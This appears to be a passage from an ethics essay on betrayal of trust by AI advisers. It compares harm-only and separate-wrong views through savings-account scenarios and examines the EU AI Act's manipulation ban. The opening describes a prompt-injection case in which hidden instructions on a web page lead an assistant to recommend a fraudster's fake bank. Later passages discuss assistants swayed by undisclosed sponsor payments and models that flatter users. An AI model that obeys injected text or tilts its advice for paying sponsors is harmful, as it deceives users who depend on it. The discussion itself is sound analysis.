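Schneier predicts that criminals and governments will tamper with AI advisers. One technique, prompt injection, hides instructions in something an assistant reads, and the assistant can't tell them from legitimate data. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction on a page that compares savings accounts, and the client's assistant reads the page and recommends the fraudster's fake bank.

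The fraudster abuses her trust in the assistant by using that trust to deceive her, like someone who forges a letter from her adviser. But he doesn't betray her trust, because she trusted the assistant and the company, not him, and he owes her only the honesty that everyone owes her. Abuse of trust therefore includes cases where the victim trusted somebody else, as well as cases like Tom's lie to Ruth about Leeds, where the victim trusted the liar himself.

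The company knew that its users were trusting it, so whether it wronged the client depends on what it did about security. If it took every reasonable precaution, it has let her down without wronging her. If it knew about the weakness and ignored it to save money, she has a complaint against it as well as against the fraudster. She might have a complaint against the company even if no fraudster had exploited the weakness. Schneier holds that a company that fails to guarantee the integrity of its data has committed a breach "even if no one deliberately manipulated that data", much as it would by leaving personal records on a public website that nobody visited. As with the traveller's letters, a defender of the harm-only view can explain the complaint by the risk of harm.

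Ryder's definition doesn't easily separate the fraudster's victim from the other users. Whether a bank has paid the company, training has gone wrong or a stranger has tampered with a web page, the assistant gives misleading advice to someone who depends on it. But different people owe these victims apologies, and the restaurant owner who read the flattery on Monday may be owed little more than an explanation.

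### Where the two views give different advice

Suppose two savings accounts are equally good, and one of the banks pays an AI company £30 for each customer its assistant sends. The contract applies only when accounts are tied, so the payment never leads to worse advice. The company has told users that it takes no such payments. On the harm-only view, the company's denial is a lie, but the users' trust doesn't make it worse, and a regulator with a small staff should spend its time on companies whose customers lose money. On the separate-wrong view, the company has also failed people who trusted it to be impartial, so the regulator has a reason to act even though no customer has lost money.

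The views also differ about users who were wary all along. Suppose a paid recommendation costs anyone who follows it £40, and that half of trusting users follow it but only a tenth of wary ones. The expected loss is £20 for a trusting user and £4 for a wary one, so the harm-only view would give most protection to the trusting. O'Neil would also single out the trusting, but because only they can complain of betrayed trust. Neither view seems quite fair to a woman who distrusts an assistant but has to use it because her bank has closed its branches and its phone line. Schneier notes that people sometimes have no choice but to entrust themselves to powerful organisations. A duty of loyalty that didn't depend on trust, like a solicitor's, would protect her as well.

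A warning label might reduce the harm without removing the wrong. "AI can make mistakes" may prompt a user to check an answer, but she won't learn from it that a bank has paid for that answer. Another label can end the deception but leave the harm. If the assistant says "This bank pays us £30 if you open an account", it no longer deceives her about the payment, but she may still take a worse rate because she is too busy to compare. Someone who holds the harm-only view should judge both labels by how much money they save people. In the book experiment, a warning and labels made little difference to what people chose. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites evidence that labelling a system as AI can even deepen people's trust in it.

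On the separate-wrong view, the label has to change what the company owes the user. It can do so if she understands it and freely accepts the arrangement, since she then no longer trusts the company to be impartial. A sentence in the terms of service that she accepted two years ago would not be enough. Manzini and colleagues point out that people often don't read such terms and can't foresee everything they will later use an assistant for. Klenk adds that openness doesn't always end manipulation. An estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh baking is still manipulating buyers, even if they know exactly why he does it. Klenk also warns that defining manipulation as hidden influence invites companies to leave victims with the job of spotting it.

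Tests of AI systems could measure either harm or disloyalty. To test for harm, researchers could measure how much money people lose after following an assistant's advice. To test for disloyalty, they could ask the assistant the same question with and without a sponsor's instruction and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the instruction changes 200 of 1,000 answers, but only 20 of the new answers would cost a user money. The harm test would record 20 failures and the loyalty test 200. Researchers who hold the harm-only view could still use the loyalty test, because a sponsor that makes harmless changes may later make harmful ones. But they would treat the other 180 changed answers as warning signs, while someone who holds the separate-wrong view could count each of them as a failure if the company had promised impartiality.

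Neither kind of test would catch everything. A model that flatters everyone has no sponsor to remove, so its answers wouldn't change. Klenk's account suggests testing instead whether the developers would still have chosen the same training method if a more honest one had been available. This would test the developers, and it would need their cooperation or a court order.

Finally, the views can lead to different payments. Suppose 100,000 people follow a paid recommendation, the bank pays the company £30 for each of them, and each loses £8 in interest. If the company compensated them in full, it would pay £800,000 and keep £2.2 million of its £3 million. If it had to surrender its profit, as Boardman did, it would keep nothing. If the recommended account were as good as the alternative, no compensation would be due, but the company would still have £3 million to surrender.

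A defender of the harm-only view can also support taking the whole profit, because companies will cheat if it is profitable. But deterrence works just as well if the money goes to the government, whereas users have their own claim to it if the company owed them loyalty. Taking profits would help victims of flattery less, because nobody could tell how much of a company's income came from it.

### The harm threshold in European law

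The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, but only if they do enough damage. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, including the changes that EU legislators adopted in July. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, if four further conditions hold:

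- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances, and it also applies only if the exploitation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

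The ban on manipulation fits the harm-only view quite closely. It covers harm that is only likely, so a company can break it even if nobody is harmed. But a company that sold the choice between two equally good accounts would probably not break it, however plainly it had lied about doing so. The client who lost a little interest would also have trouble showing significant harm. A lawyer might argue that small losses to 100,000 people add up to significant harm to a group, but the article's wording doesn't settle whether they do. The restaurant owner's loss may be large enough, but it is hard to call flattery that nobody intended "purposefully manipulative". The article doesn't mention whether the victim trusted the system, or whether its maker had promised to be on her side.

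Krook also worries about harm that builds up slowly. The Act can cover such harm, but he doubts it will stop a chatbot from worsening someone's mental health through months of conversations that each seem insignificant. He wrote before the 2026 amendments, which left the wording on manipulation unchanged.

Officials have little experience with the AI Act's prohibitions so far. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them that month, but the enforcement rules were to apply only from 2 August 2026. Most of the member states that attended a consultation saw no need yet to change the list of banned practices. According to the report, the Act also leaves other EU prohibitions in place, so a practice that Article 5 does not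 cover may still break another law.

In the same report, the Commission says the banned practices violate fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature". That sounds closer to the separate-wrong view. It fits badly with the threshold for manipulation, because a practice that is wrong by its nature should not become acceptable when the victim loses only £8. The July amendments added two bans with no such threshold. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), they were to apply from 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. Under the first ban, a woman whose face appears in an image doesn't have to show that it damaged her health or career.

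Lawmakers may have had good reasons to treat manipulation differently. It is usually clear whether someone agreed to an intimate image, but philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is, and a ban without a threshold might catch much ordinary advertising. A narrower rule could avoid that problem by forbidding companies to sell influence over answers they have presented as independent. To enforce it, a court would need to know what the company had told its users and who had paid it, but would not need to define manipulation or measure anyone's loss.
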